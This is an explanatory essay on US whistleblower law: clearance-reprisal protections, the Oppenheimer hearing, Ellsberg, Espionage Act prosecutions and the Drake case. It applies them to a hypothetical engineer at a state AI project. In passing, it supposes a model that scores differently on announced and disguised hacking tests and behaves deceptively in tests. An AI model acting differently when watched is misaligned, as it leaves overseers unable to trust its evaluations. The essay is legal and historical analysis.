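### Directive 19 and the ban on clearance reprisals

Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama signed in October 2012, gave intelligence staff their first specific protection against reprisal, according to DeVine. It also barred officials anywhere in the executive branch from taking away someone's access to classified information as punishment for a protected disclosure. Congress wrote that ban into law in 2014, at 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j).

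Unlike most of the engineer's protections, Section 3341(j) depends little on who the employer is. It covers employees across the executive branch and, since 2018, contractors' staff. It applies to need-to-know decisions as well as clearances, so removing someone from a compartment in retaliation is also illegal.

The engineer must first seek a remedy from the agency that took the clearance away. Suppose the agency suspends the clearance on 1 March 2027 while it investigates some unpaid debts. The law gives the engineer no appeal against an investigative suspension that lasts a year or less. If the agency revokes the clearance in February 2028, the engineer has 90 days to appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the agency must restore the engineer, as far as practicable, to the position they would otherwise have been in, and the remedy can include back pay and up to $300,000 in damages, but the training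 run that worried the engineer would probably have ended long before.

To win, the engineer must show that the disclosure contributed to the decision. The agency can still defeat the claim if it proves by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. If the reviewers find it more likely than not that the engineer would have lost the clearance over the debts alone, the agency wins, even if they are sure that the disclosure also played a part. Under the statute, they must also give "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, an agency that makes the same argument about an ordinary dismissal needs clear and convincing evidence, which is a much higher standard.

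An engineer who loses the agency's internal review can ask the intelligence community's inspector general to convene an external review panel of three inspectors general. The directive gave a panel 180 days to review a claim but set no deadline for deciding whether to convene one. If the panel finds a reprisal, it can recommend that the agency reconsider the clearance, but the agency head may reject that advice. The statute allows no lawsuit over the merits of the clearance decision.

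### How often complainants win

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community completed six investigations of alleged reprisal. It found no reprisal in five. It partly upheld the sixth, in which an employee of the Director of National Intelligence's office said that the office had twice denied them promotion and not paid them for some of their work. This led to one recommendation to that office's chief operating officer.

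None of the six summaries mentions a revoked clearance. In the closest case, a contractor said that two officials had cut off their access to computer systems, blocked a polygraph examination and recommended ending their contract. The inspector general's office did not substantiate the claim. Four of the six cases have numbers beginning with 23. If that means the office opened them in 2023, they took about two years or more.

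Requests for external panels have piled up. In the same six months the office received five new requests, closed three and was still considering 28. One panel was open, but its members had not yet received their assignments. At three closures every six months, the office would need more than four and a half years to clear the 28, even if it received no new requests. One former intelligence employee complained that an officer had improperly refused someone a panel. The office found that the former employee had no standing to use the urgent-concern procedure, but it reviewed its handling of panel requests and moved the work to its lawyers in February 2026.

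Older figures look worse. In 2018 the Daily Beast described an unpublished review of 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies. Investigators had upheld only one of them, which took 742 days.

These numbers don't measure how often agencies retaliate. Some complainants are mistaken, and others use a reprisal claim to fight a deserved penalty, so even a fair system would reject many claims. A rejected claim may still be true, because the employee couldn't get the evidence or because the agency persuaded reviewers that it would have acted anyway. As with urgent-concern complaints, nobody can add up a reliable total across the agencies. The published figures also don't separate clearance cases from disputes over pay or promotion, and they leave out everyone who settled, resigned or said nothing.

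### The Oppenheimer hearing

After the war Robert Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, the group of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear programme. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee considered whether the United States should start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. They doubted that the existing design would work, and most of them thought the country should never build a weapon that could kill so many civilians. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

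Oppenheimer had given secret advice to the officials entitled to receive it. He stayed on the committee until 1952, and he dropped his technical objections after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. But he had made enemies, including Lewis Strauss, a supporter of the hydrogen bomb who became chairman of the commission in 1953. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret material. Strauss told Oppenheimer he could resign quietly as a consultant or contest the charges, and he contested them.

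Much of the evidence against Oppenheimer was real. His wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all been members of the Communist Party, and he had given money to causes the party supported until 1942. Early in 1943 Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley, told him that an engineer they both knew could pass technical information to Soviet diplomats. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to tell security officers. He then withheld Chevalier's name and falsely said that an intermediary had approached three people. He named Chevalier only when General Groves ordered him to.

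At the hearing, Oppenheimer admitted that he had made the story up. Asked why, he said, "Because I was an idiot." A security officer today would take a lie like that seriously. Oppenheimer had also stayed friends with Chevalier and had visited him in Paris in December 1953.

But the commission had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947, and his advice on the hydrogen bomb came later. The hearing board, which sat in April and May 1954, voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found him loyal and unusually discreet, but gave his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason for doubt, because they thought his lack of enthusiasm had discouraged other scientists. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented, objecting that the board was refusing to clear Oppenheimer because of facts the commission had already accepted.

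The commissioners upheld the result on 29 June by four votes to one, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract expired. In the main opinion, the majority relied on his associations and false statements, which they treated as defects of character, rather than on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. That change of grounds would help an agency today. Under section 3341(j), the commission could argue that the lie about Chevalier was enough to justify the decision, and reviewers would have to defer to its assessment of the threat. His case might not reach that stage, because officials could call his advice a policy dispute, which DeVine says the protections for intelligence staff do not cover.

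Oppenheimer remained head of the Institute for Advanced Study, but he never advised the government on secret matters again. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest. No one can count how many advisers softened their opinions afterwards. President Johnson gave him the Enrico Fermi Award in December 1963, a little over three years before he died, but the government did not restore his clearance.

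In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and treated Oppenheimer unfairly, but she did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance. Some historians believe that he secretly belonged to the Communist Party before the war, but they have found no good evidence that he spied.

The lawyers' unequal access to information was one of the hearing's worst defects. The commission's counsel, Roger Robb, quickly received a clearance and studied the FBI's files with the board before the hearing began. Lloyd Garrison, who represented Oppenheimer, had no clearance and had to leave the room when the discussion turned to classified matters. The FBI also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and told Strauss what it heard.

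### The lawyer's clearance

An engineer on a state project would face Garrison's problem before any hearing began. Someone has to work out which statute applies, who may receive the report and whether the results fit the definition of an urgent concern. A lawyer can hardly judge that without hearing what the model did, but telling a lawyer who isn't cleared to hear it is an unauthorised disclosure. Few lawyers hold clearances, and the government decides which lawyers get them. A lawyer for the person who complained about Gabbard in 2025 also had no access to the classified complaint.

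Mark Zaid, who also worked on the complaint about Gabbard, had held a security clearance for more than twenty years. He had represented the Ukraine complainant in 2019, and Trump had called him a "sleazeball" at a rally. In February 2025 he sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. The next month Gabbard announced on social media that she had revoked his clearance, and on 22 March the president ordered every agency to do the same. The president's memorandum named 14 other people, according to *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (Cappelletti, 2025). In an interview, Gabbard agreed that the revocations had been "fun". Agencies then refused to let Zaid see even documents he had filed for clients.

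Zaid sued in May 2025. The government relied on *Egan* and *Lee*, but it conceded that the agencies had revoked his clearance without any of the usual process. On 23 December Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to stop enforcing the memorandum against him. Ali accepted that he could not review an official's judgement that a particular person was a risk, but he found that nobody had made such a judgement about Zaid. The government had denied Zaid an individual assessment because of the clients he represented, and Ali held that a court could review that denial because it concerned the method of revoking the clearance rather than the reasons for revoking it.

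The government appealed in January 2026. It said it would obey the order in the meantime, but left open the possibility of intelligence agencies revoking the clearance again for new reasons (Foretek, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*, 2026). In March, civil-liberties groups including the Knight Institute filed a brief supporting Zaid, arguing that such revocations deter lawyers from taking whistleblowers as clients (Knight Institute, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, 2026).

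Three judges heard the appeal on 14 May, the same day as appeals over orders that had punished four law firms partly by suspending clearances. Much of the argument in Zaid's case was about whether courts could hear it at all. According to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*, his lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said that agencies had begun the inquiry in earlier cases, but in this one the president had announced the result and left the agencies to carry it out.

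In the law-firm cases, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, agreed that no court could review such a decision. He said the only remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation (Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*).

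The appeals court had apparently not ruled by 19 November. That day Paul Clement, who represents the law firms, said he could imagine the government going to the Supreme Court, especially if the judges were divided (Simson 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). There was no public sign of a decision in Zaid's case by early December.

If the government wins, a president could remove, one by one and without giving a reason, the cleared lawyers who take whistleblowers' cases. If Zaid wins, agencies would have to investigate each lawyer individually and let them respond. An agency that did so and still found the lawyer untrustworthy could rely on *Lee* to keep courts from reviewing its reasons, as it could with the engineer.

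## Ellsberg and the criminal law on giving secrets to the press

An engineer whose complaint has stalled and whose clearance has been suspended might call a reporter. The best-known precedent is Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971. He never went to prison for it because the Nixon administration had broken the law while pursuing him, and no court decided whether he had committed a crime. Later courts have mostly ruled against people who did something similar.

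### The Pentagon study

Ellsberg, a former Marine officer with a Harvard doctorate, was an analyst at the RAND Corporation in California, which did much of its work for the Pentagon. He moved to the Pentagon in 1964, spent two years in Vietnam for the State Department and returned to RAND in 1967. In June of that year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, ordered a history of American decisions on Vietnam since 1945, and Ellsberg drafted part of it. The study filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages, many of them original cables and memoranda. The Pentagon stamped it Top Secret and made only 15 copies, two of which went to RAND. Ellsberg had the necessary clearance, and his research on the lessons of the war gave him a reason to read the whole study.

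Ellsberg found that one administration after another had misled the public. In 1964, for example, President Johnson's advisers were planning to bomb North Vietnam while he campaigned as the candidate who would not widen the war. In October 1969 Ellsberg began carrying the volumes out of RAND in his briefcase and photocopying them at night with Anthony Russo, a former colleague.

Ellsberg tried Congress before the press. The ICWPA would not be passed for almost thirty years, so he approached members who opposed the war. He hoped one of them would publish the study, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, accepted some copies and asked the Pentagon for an official set. The Pentagon refused, and Fulbright would not release the copies he had. Senator George McGovern seemed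 willing at first, then declined. After more than a year, Ellsberg had reached powerful people with authentic evidence, but the public still didn't know what the study contained.

In March 1971 Ellsberg showed the study to Neil Sheehan, a New York Times reporter, and let him read it and take notes but not copy it. Sheehan copied it anyway, as he admitted in an interview that the Times published after his death in 2021. Ellsberg had withheld four volumes on secret peace negotiations because he feared that releasing them would disrupt diplomacy.

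The Times printed its first article on 13 June 1971. Two days later a federal judge temporarily stopped the series at the government's request. Ellsberg, by then in hiding, got copies to the Washington Post and then to other papers, so each time the government stopped one newspaper, another began printing.

Fulbright and McGovern had refused to make the study public, but on 29 June Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a night meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the study for hours and placed thousands of pages in the subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution shielded him and his aide from questioning about the meeting, but not about arranging for a private publisher to print the papers. A senator who obtained documents from a state AI project could probably rely on the same protection, but it would not cover the engineer who handed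 them over.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers on 30 June 1971, by six votes to three. Its short, unsigned opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* held that there is a heavy presumption against any attempt to stop publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, and that the government had not overcome that presumption.

All nine justices wrote separately, and the six in the majority disagreed on why the newspapers should win. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment ruled out orders blocking publication. William Brennan would have allowed one only if the government proved that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause harm comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Potter Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he couldn't say that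 releasing any of them would surely do direct and irreparable damage. Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had twice refused to give the president the power to block publication. The dissenters, Warren Burger, John Harlan and Harry Blackmun, objected that the case had been rushed and wanted judges to defer more to the executive.

None of this protected Ellsberg. Byron White, who voted for the newspapers, was confident that publication would do substantial harm. He wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding criminal convictions on facts too weak to justify an injunction against publication. He also thought the Espionage Act's language could apply to newspapers as well as their sources. Because the ruling concerns attempts to block publication, it gives a reporter considerable protection before publication and less afterwards, and it gives the source none.

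White also left room for injunctions authorised by Congress, because he refused this one "at least in the absence of" such authorisation. The Atomic Energy Act does authorise injunctions, and Judge Warren relied on it when he blocked the *Progressive* article in 1979. If Congress extended that act to frontier AI, the government would have a stronger case for blocking an article about it than it had in 1971.

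### A trial without a verdict

Ellsberg surrendered in Boston on 28 June 1971 and said openly he had released the study. Prosecutors eventually charged him with 12 felonies, including conspiracy, theft of government property and violations of the Espionage Act, with a combined maximum sentence of 115 years. They charged Russo too. The trial opened in Los Angeles in January 1973 before Judge Matthew Byrne. The defence argued that releasing a history of old decisions could not injure the national defence, and that nobody had stolen anything, since the government still had its originals.

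By Ellsberg's account, when his lawyer asked him why he had copied the papers, the prosecutor objected that the question was irrelevant, and Judge Byrne agreed. The lawyer said he had never heard of a case in which a defendant could not tell the jury why he had acted, and Byrne replied that he was hearing of one now.

In late April the court learned that men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist in September 1971, looking for material to discredit Ellsberg. It then learned that the FBI had overheard Ellsberg on a wiretap and that the records had gone missing. During the trial, one of Nixon's closest aides had also asked Byrne whether he was interested in becoming director of the FBI. On 11 May 1973, before the jury had begun to deliberate, Byrne dismissed every charge because of the government's misconduct.

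So there was still no court ruling on whether the Espionage Act covered someone who gave secrets to a newspaper instead of a foreign power, or on whether copying information counted as stealing it. An engineer prosecuted for a leak can't count on a dismissal like Ellsberg's, because a government that behaved properly would take the case to a verdict.

### What prosecutors must prove

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, soon after the United States entered the First World War. It is the main law used against leaking, though it never mentions leaks and rarely uses the word "classified". No single American law forbids every unauthorised disclosure, as Mulligan and Elsea (2023) explain in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*. Prosecutors usually rely on two subsections of section 793. Subsection (d) covers people who hold national defence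 information lawfully, such as an engineer with a security clearance. Subsection (e) covers people who hold it without authorisation, such as a former employee who kept a file or an outsider who received one. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

Suppose the engineer prints a page showing the model's hacking scores on the announced and disguised tests, and gives it to a reporter. The prosecution must prove that the page related to the national defence, that the reporter was not entitled to receive it, and that the engineer handed it over wilfully. In some contexts the Supreme Court has taken "wilfully" to mean that the person knew the act was unlawful. Anyone who had signed a secrecy agreement and completed the annual training would find it hard to deny knowing that.

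In 1941 the Supreme Court defined "national defence" broadly enough to include "national preparedness". Lower courts have since required the government to show that it kept the information closely held and that releasing it could do damage, but not that any damage occurred. A Secret stamp is strong evidence on these points but does not settle them. One appeals judge warned in 1988 that if the stamp were enough, the Espionage Act would become the "simple Government Secrets Act" that Congress had refused to pass.

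If the engineer describes the scores over the phone instead of handing over the page, prosecutors must also prove that the engineer had reason to believe the information could be used to injure the United States or help any foreign nation. This is rarely hard to prove. In the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, a judge held that when a defendant has been trained in the classification system, jurors can largely infer this belief from the fact that the information is classified.

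The engineer would also have trouble arguing that the information was harmless. If the government uses the model to defend its networks, a foreign intelligence service would benefit from knowing that the model's tests can't be trusted. The prosecution could therefore use the very problem the engineer wanted to warn people about as evidence of potential harm.

Other parts of the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information* require prosecutors to prove more than subsections (d) and (e) do. Subsection (a) punishes people who collect information about defence sites with "intent or reason to believe" that it "is to be used" to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The Supreme Court read that language as requiring bad faith. Subsections (d) and (e) require only reason to believe that the information "could be used" that way, and they don't require even that for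 documents.

Restricted Data has separate penalties under the Atomic Energy Act. Someone who discloses it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. Someone without that intent who has reason to believe the data "will be utilized" in that way faces up to ten years. That standard is harder to prove than the Espionage Act's "could be used". A government or contractor employee who knowingly gives Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, without any such intent or belief, faces only a fine under the Atomic Energy Act. This lighter penalty would do little to protect an engineer who disclosed a transcript in which a model designed a warhead, because prosecutors could charge the same disclosure under the Espionage Act.

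### Why the jury seldom hears about motive

A judge admits evidence only if it bears on something the jury has to decide. Neither subsection makes guilt depend on why the defendant disclosed the information or whether the public benefited, so prosecutors ask judges to exclude evidence of both, and judges usually agree.

The leading case is *United States v. Morison*. Samuel Loring Morison, an analyst at a Navy intelligence centre, sent classified satellite photographs of a Soviet ship under construction to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. In 1985 he became the first person convicted of supplying secrets to the press. He said he wanted Americans to see how serious the Soviet threat was and support a larger defence budget. He also argued that Congress had aimed the Espionage Act at spies. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It held that a good motive was no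 defence, because Morison had deliberately given photographs he knew to be classified to someone not entitled to have them, and that the First Amendment did not protect him.

In 2006, Judge T. S. Ellis took a narrower view in the prosecution of two pro-Israel lobbyists who had received secrets from a Pentagon analyst. He ruled that when someone passes on spoken information, the government must prove a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009. In 2011 and 2012, judges in two leak cases declined to follow Ellis and held that the government did not have to prove intent to do harm.

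There are sound reasons to keep motive out of the trial. Sincere people can badly misjudge what a disclosure will do, and jurors who haven't seen all the relevant secret information may not be able to correct them. Motives are also often mixed. The government said Morison hoped for money and a job from *Jane's*, where he already worked part-time. But excluding motive means a jury could convict the engineer without learning that managers had ignored the test results. According to Mulligan and Elsea, no American leaker has ever won an acquittal because the public interest justified the disclosure. A public-interest defence would require changing the law.

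After a conviction, the judge may still consider the defendant's motive in deciding the sentence. Motive also affects whether prosecutors bring charges and how hard they bargain. Most people charged with leaking to the press have pleaded guilty, because a trial gives them so little chance to explain their motives.

### Sentences since Morison

Prosecutions of people who leaked to the press were very rare for decades but became more common after 2009. The table lists some of the main cases, most of which Mulligan and Elsea describe.

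| Defendant | What they disclosed | Conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Loring Morison, Navy analyst | Satellite photographs, to *Jane's Defence Weekly* | Espionage Act and theft | 2 years (1985); pardoned in 2001 |
| Shamai Leibowitz, FBI translator | Reportedly, transcripts of wiretaps on the Israeli embassy, to a blogger | Disclosing communications intelligence | 20 months (2010) |
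| Thomas Drake, NSA official | Alleged mismanagement at the NSA, to the Baltimore Sun | Misdemeanour misuse of a computer | 1 year's probation and community service (2011) |
| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst | More than 250,000 diplomatic cables, an airstrike video and other files, to WikiLeaks | Espionage Act and other offences, by court-martial | 35 years (2013); commuted in 2017 |
| Stephen Kim, State Department analyst | A report on North Korea, to Fox News | Espionage Act | 13 months (2014) |
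| Jeffrey Sterling, CIA officer | A covert operation against Iran's nuclear programme, to a New York Times reporter | Espionage Act and other offences | 42 months (2015) |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | A report on Russian hacking before the 2016 election, to The Intercept | Espionage Act | 63 months (2018) |
| Daniel Hale, former Air Force analyst | Documents on drone strikes, to a reporter | Espionage Act | 45 months (2021) |

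Manning received by far the longest sentence and served about seven years of it. She had disclosed an enormous amount of material, and a military court tried her. The people in the table whom civilian courts sent to prison received between 13 and 63 months, far below the statutory maximum. Winner's sentence was then the longest a civilian federal court had imposed for a leak to the media, although she had disclosed only one document. North Carolina's election officials learned from the resulting article that Russian hackers had targeted a company that supplied their software, but under the Espionage Act she could not use that benefit as a defence.

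Hale had worked on drone operations in Afghanistan. One document he disclosed showed that during one five-month period, nearly nine in ten people killed in airstrikes were not the intended targets. He pleaded guilty to one count in 2021 and wrote to the judge that his conscience had driven him to act. The judge sentenced him to almost four years in prison.

Sterling's case shows that an official complaint may not protect someone who later discloses secrets to the press. He had taken his concerns about the Iranian operation to the Senate intelligence committee, as he was entitled to do, but a jury still convicted him of nine felonies for disclosures to a reporter.

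Drake faced ten felony charges, five under the Espionage Act, but did better because much of the information turned out to be unclassified or already public. The judge also ruled that the government's proposed substitutes for classified evidence would not let Drake present his case properly. Prosecutors settled for a misdemeanour, and at sentencing the judge reportedly called the government's treatment of him "unconscionable". Secrecy can occasionally help a defendant if the government can't prove its case without revealing more than it wants to.

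Rank seems to matter too. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, gave highly classified notebooks to his biographer, with whom he was having an affair. He pleaded guilty in 2015 to a misdemeanour and received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine. The biographer had clearances and her book did not reveal the secrets, so the cases are not identical, but few junior analysts could expect a similar plea deal.

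Recipients also run some risk. The government has never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing secrets, but it charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, over Manning's documents. In 2024, after five years in a British prison, he pleaded guilty to one Espionage Act conspiracy count. On the wording of subsection (e), an outside AI researcher who received classified test results and passed them to colleagues for a second opinion could commit the same offence as a leaker.

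### The cases of 2026

In January 2026 a federal grand jury in Maryland indicted Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems engineer for a government contractor, on five counts of sending national defence information to a Washington Post reporter and one of keeping it illegally. Each count carries up to ten years in prison, according to Cole, Polantz and Voytek (2026), in *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*. A prosecutor said Perez-Lugones had told investigators he was angry about recent government activity.

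The official announcement, published in Southern Maryland News Net's *PG County Man Charged for Unlawful Transmission & Retention* (2026), alleges that he took screenshots of reports inside a secure facility, pasted them into other files to disguise them, and carried printouts home. Investigators said they found a document marked Secret in a lunch box in his car.

The FBI also searched the home of the reporter, Hannah Natanson, before dawn on 14 January, although prosecutors had not charged her. Agents took her phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and a smartwatch, according to The Independent's *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case*. A magistrate judge temporarily barred the government from examining the devices. Natanson had recently written that she had gained hundreds of new sources inside the government, so a search like this can alarm many people unconnected to the case,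 including some who have told her nothing secret.

On 23 October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman in Washington (Justice Department, *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information*, 2026). Brinksman developed software for a CIA contractor. He is accused of opening at least five classified reports and passing details to the journalist Aída Chávez, who published articles based on them in her online newsletter between March and October (Gosztola, *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*, 2026). The subjects included Israel and the war against Iran. The reports allegedly had nothing to do with his job (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, 2026).

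Prosecutors describe Chávez as the accused contractor's romantic partner. In September she wrote that the public deserved to know about the CIA assessments she was reporting, but after *Morison*, a jury would probably not get to consider whether it did. The FBI's affidavit relies on phone records, emails, database logs and badge swipes, according to Khaleej Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026).

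Such records quickly narrowed the search in Winner's case. Only six people had printed the report she leaked, and investigators found that she had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. A state AI project would probably log access at least as closely. If a newspaper printed the engineer's two scores, and eight people had opened both sets of results, the FBI would start with those eight. Investigators would likely identify an engineer in a small compartment even if the reporter kept the engineer's name secret.

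### What the Pentagon Papers changed

The Papers had their largest effect on Nixon's presidency, although the study ended in 1968, before he took office, and mainly embarrassed his Democratic predecessors. Nixon feared further leaks, and in July 1971 his aides set up a secret White House unit, later known as the Plumbers, to stop them. Two men who worked for it, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, organised the burglary of the psychiatrist's office. In June 1972 they helped organise the break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building. In the cover-up that followed, the White House also tried to hide the earlier burglary. In July 1974 a House committee approved articles of impeachment, one of which cited the secret unit and its attempt to deny a defendant a fair trial. Nixon resigned the next month.

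The effect on public trust is harder to isolate. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, about three-quarters of people in 1964 said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right all or most of the time. The figure was 54 per cent in 1970, 53 per cent in 1972 (the year after publication) and 36 per cent in 1974. The survey therefore shows no sudden collapse when the Papers appeared, and most of the fall came either before them or after the Watergate revelations. The Papers gave documentary proof of something many people already believed.

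The case that the Pentagon Papers shortened the war is weaker still. A Gallup poll in May 1971, before publication, found that 61 per cent of Americans already thought sending troops had been a mistake. Nixon had already cut the number of soldiers in Vietnam to less than half its 1969 peak. In 1972 he sharply increased the bombing of North Vietnam and then won re-election, carrying 49 states. Ellsberg himself accepted that the Papers had not changed Nixon's policy as he had hoped.

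He thought they had helped to end the war indirectly, because the crimes committed against him weakened Nixon. Historians disagree. Larry Berman argues that Nixon signed the peace agreement of January 1973 expecting North Vietnam to break it, and meant to respond with bombers until Watergate made that impossible. If so, Ellsberg's disclosure helped to keep American forces from returning. Jeffrey Kimball thinks that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger mainly wanted a decent interval between the American withdrawal and South Vietnam's defeat, in which case Watergate made much less difference. Either way, the effect depended on the White House responding with a burglary, which no whistleblower could have planned.

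Historians also dispute how dangerous the disclosure was. David Rudenstine, who studied the government's secret court filings, concluded that officials had real grounds for concern about some passages. John Prados examined the specific items they had listed and found the claims weak. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case before the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. His view carries weight because he was admitting that he had been wrong. However, there may have been less visible harm partly because Ellsberg withheld the diplomatic volumes.

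### How far the comparison with AI holds

Justice Douglas pointed out that the documents Ellsberg released were "all history, not future events" and that none was more recent than 1968. An AI whistleblower's warning would usually concern a model that exists now, in a programme still running. Prosecutors would find it easier to argue that disclosing a current weakness could help a foreign power. A court might also be readier to stop publication, at least if the article included a working method of attack or enough detail to help a rival copy the model. A bare statement that a model had behaved deceptively in tests would still seem far from Brennan's example of endangering a troopship at sea.

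Lay readers could also understand the Pentagon Papers. They were long, and Times journalists spent about three months checking and condensing them, but a memorandum proposing to bomb a country while the president was promising restraint needed little explanation. The Pentagon's own researchers had written the study, so officials couldn't easily dismiss it as the opinion of one disgruntled employee.

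To interpret the engineer's two scores, a reader would have to know how hard the tasks were, how many times the team had run them and whether the change in wording could explain the gap between the scores. The managers could offer their innocent explanation while refusing to release the data. The public might then see specialists disagreeing and wait for someone to settle it, while the engineer was already facing prison.

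Some AI disclosures would come closer to what Ellsberg released. If a project's director told Congress in writing that a model had passed a safety test, a week after an internal memo recorded that it had failed, readers could see the contradiction without understanding the test. These documents might also reveal little about how the model works. The engineer could leave out the technical annexes, much as Ellsberg left out the negotiations. That might make the disclosure less harmful and a judge more lenient, but giving the memo to a reporter could still be a crime if it related to the national defence.

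## Snowden, the contractor who bypassed the official channels

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013 without first filing a formal complaint. When critics asked why, he pointed to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had used the official channels and later faced prison. Snowden later said that without Thomas Drake there could not have been an Edward Snowden.

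### The Trailblazer complaint

In the late 1990s the NSA was struggling to keep up with the growth of the internet and mobile phones. William Binney, one of its senior mathematicians, and his colleagues Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis built a small system called ThinThread to sort digital traffic. By Binney's account, it encrypted Americans' identities so that analysts could not see them without a warrant. The agency's leaders preferred Trailblazer, a much larger system that outside companies would build. The project began in fiscal 2000, and the NSA did not expect the system to work until fiscal 2009.

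Binney, Wiebe and Loomis retired in 2001. In September 2002 they complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has authority over the NSA because it is part of the Defense Department. Diane Roark, who had monitored the NSA for the House intelligence committee, signed the complaint too. Drake, who still worked at the agency, gave the investigators documents and testimony.

The complaint led to an audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). It lists allegations that the NSA had wasted money on Trailblazer, ignored solutions to urgent security needs and altered or suppressed studies. Officials blacked out most of the findings before releasing the audit, but a passage made public in 2011 says that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit digital networks. The audit also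 cites a July 2001 study, ordered by the House intelligence committee, that had already called Trailblazer poorly executed.

NSA managers disputed much of the audit and rejected two of its recommendations. Many interviewees asked the auditors not to name them because they feared reprisal. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by most press estimates. The complainants had been at least partly right, but it's unclear how much their complaint contributed to the decision to abandon the programme. By then the NSA's director had admitted to the Senate that it was years late and hundreds of millions of dollars over budget.

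### The raids and Drake's prosecution

In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants. In July 2007, FBI agents looking for the newspaper's sources searched the homes of all four people who had signed the Trailblazer complaint. Binney said one agent pointed a gun at him as he came out of the shower. Prosecutors never charged any of the four. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had been one of the newspaper's sources.

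John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, alleged in 2016 that the office had given the complainants' names to the Justice Department and improperly destroyed documents that could have helped Drake's defence. No court has tested his account. If he is right about the names, a confidential complaint helped make the four suspects, though the FBI might have suspected them anyway because they knew the NSA's systems and had criticised its leaders.

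Agents searched Drake's home in November 2007. He had been in contact with a Baltimore Sun reporter who wrote about Trailblazer's failings, though he said he had told her nothing classified. In April 2010 a grand jury indicted him for keeping classified documents, obstructing justice and lying to investigators. He faced up to 35 years in prison, according to The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses*. Prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information to the press (Aftergood, 2011, *Settlement Reached in Thomas Drake “Leak” Case*). His lawyers said he had kept some of the documents in his basement for the inspector general's inquiry.

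The case collapsed in June 2011, just before trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorised use of a computer. At sentencing, the prosecutor asked for a $50,000 fine to "send a message" to other government employees, or at least $10,000, the value of a whistleblowing prize Drake had won. Judge Richard Bennett refused to add to Drake's "financial devastation" (Aftergood, 2011, *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said*). Bennett called the two and a half years between the search and the indictment "unconscionable". By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

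Jesselyn Radack, who represented Drake in a separate case, hoped the result would be "the death knell" for using the Espionage Act to intimidate leakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former NSA employee pleads guilty to lesser charge in leak case* (2011). The government used the act against Snowden two years later.

Drake had also talked to a reporter, so his case doesn't prove that the government prosecuted him for using the official channel. But investigators also searched the homes of the four people who signed the complaint, and prosecutors never charged any of them. Those searches gave a junior contractor reason to be discouraged when deciding whether to trust an inspector general.

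### The disclosures of June 2013

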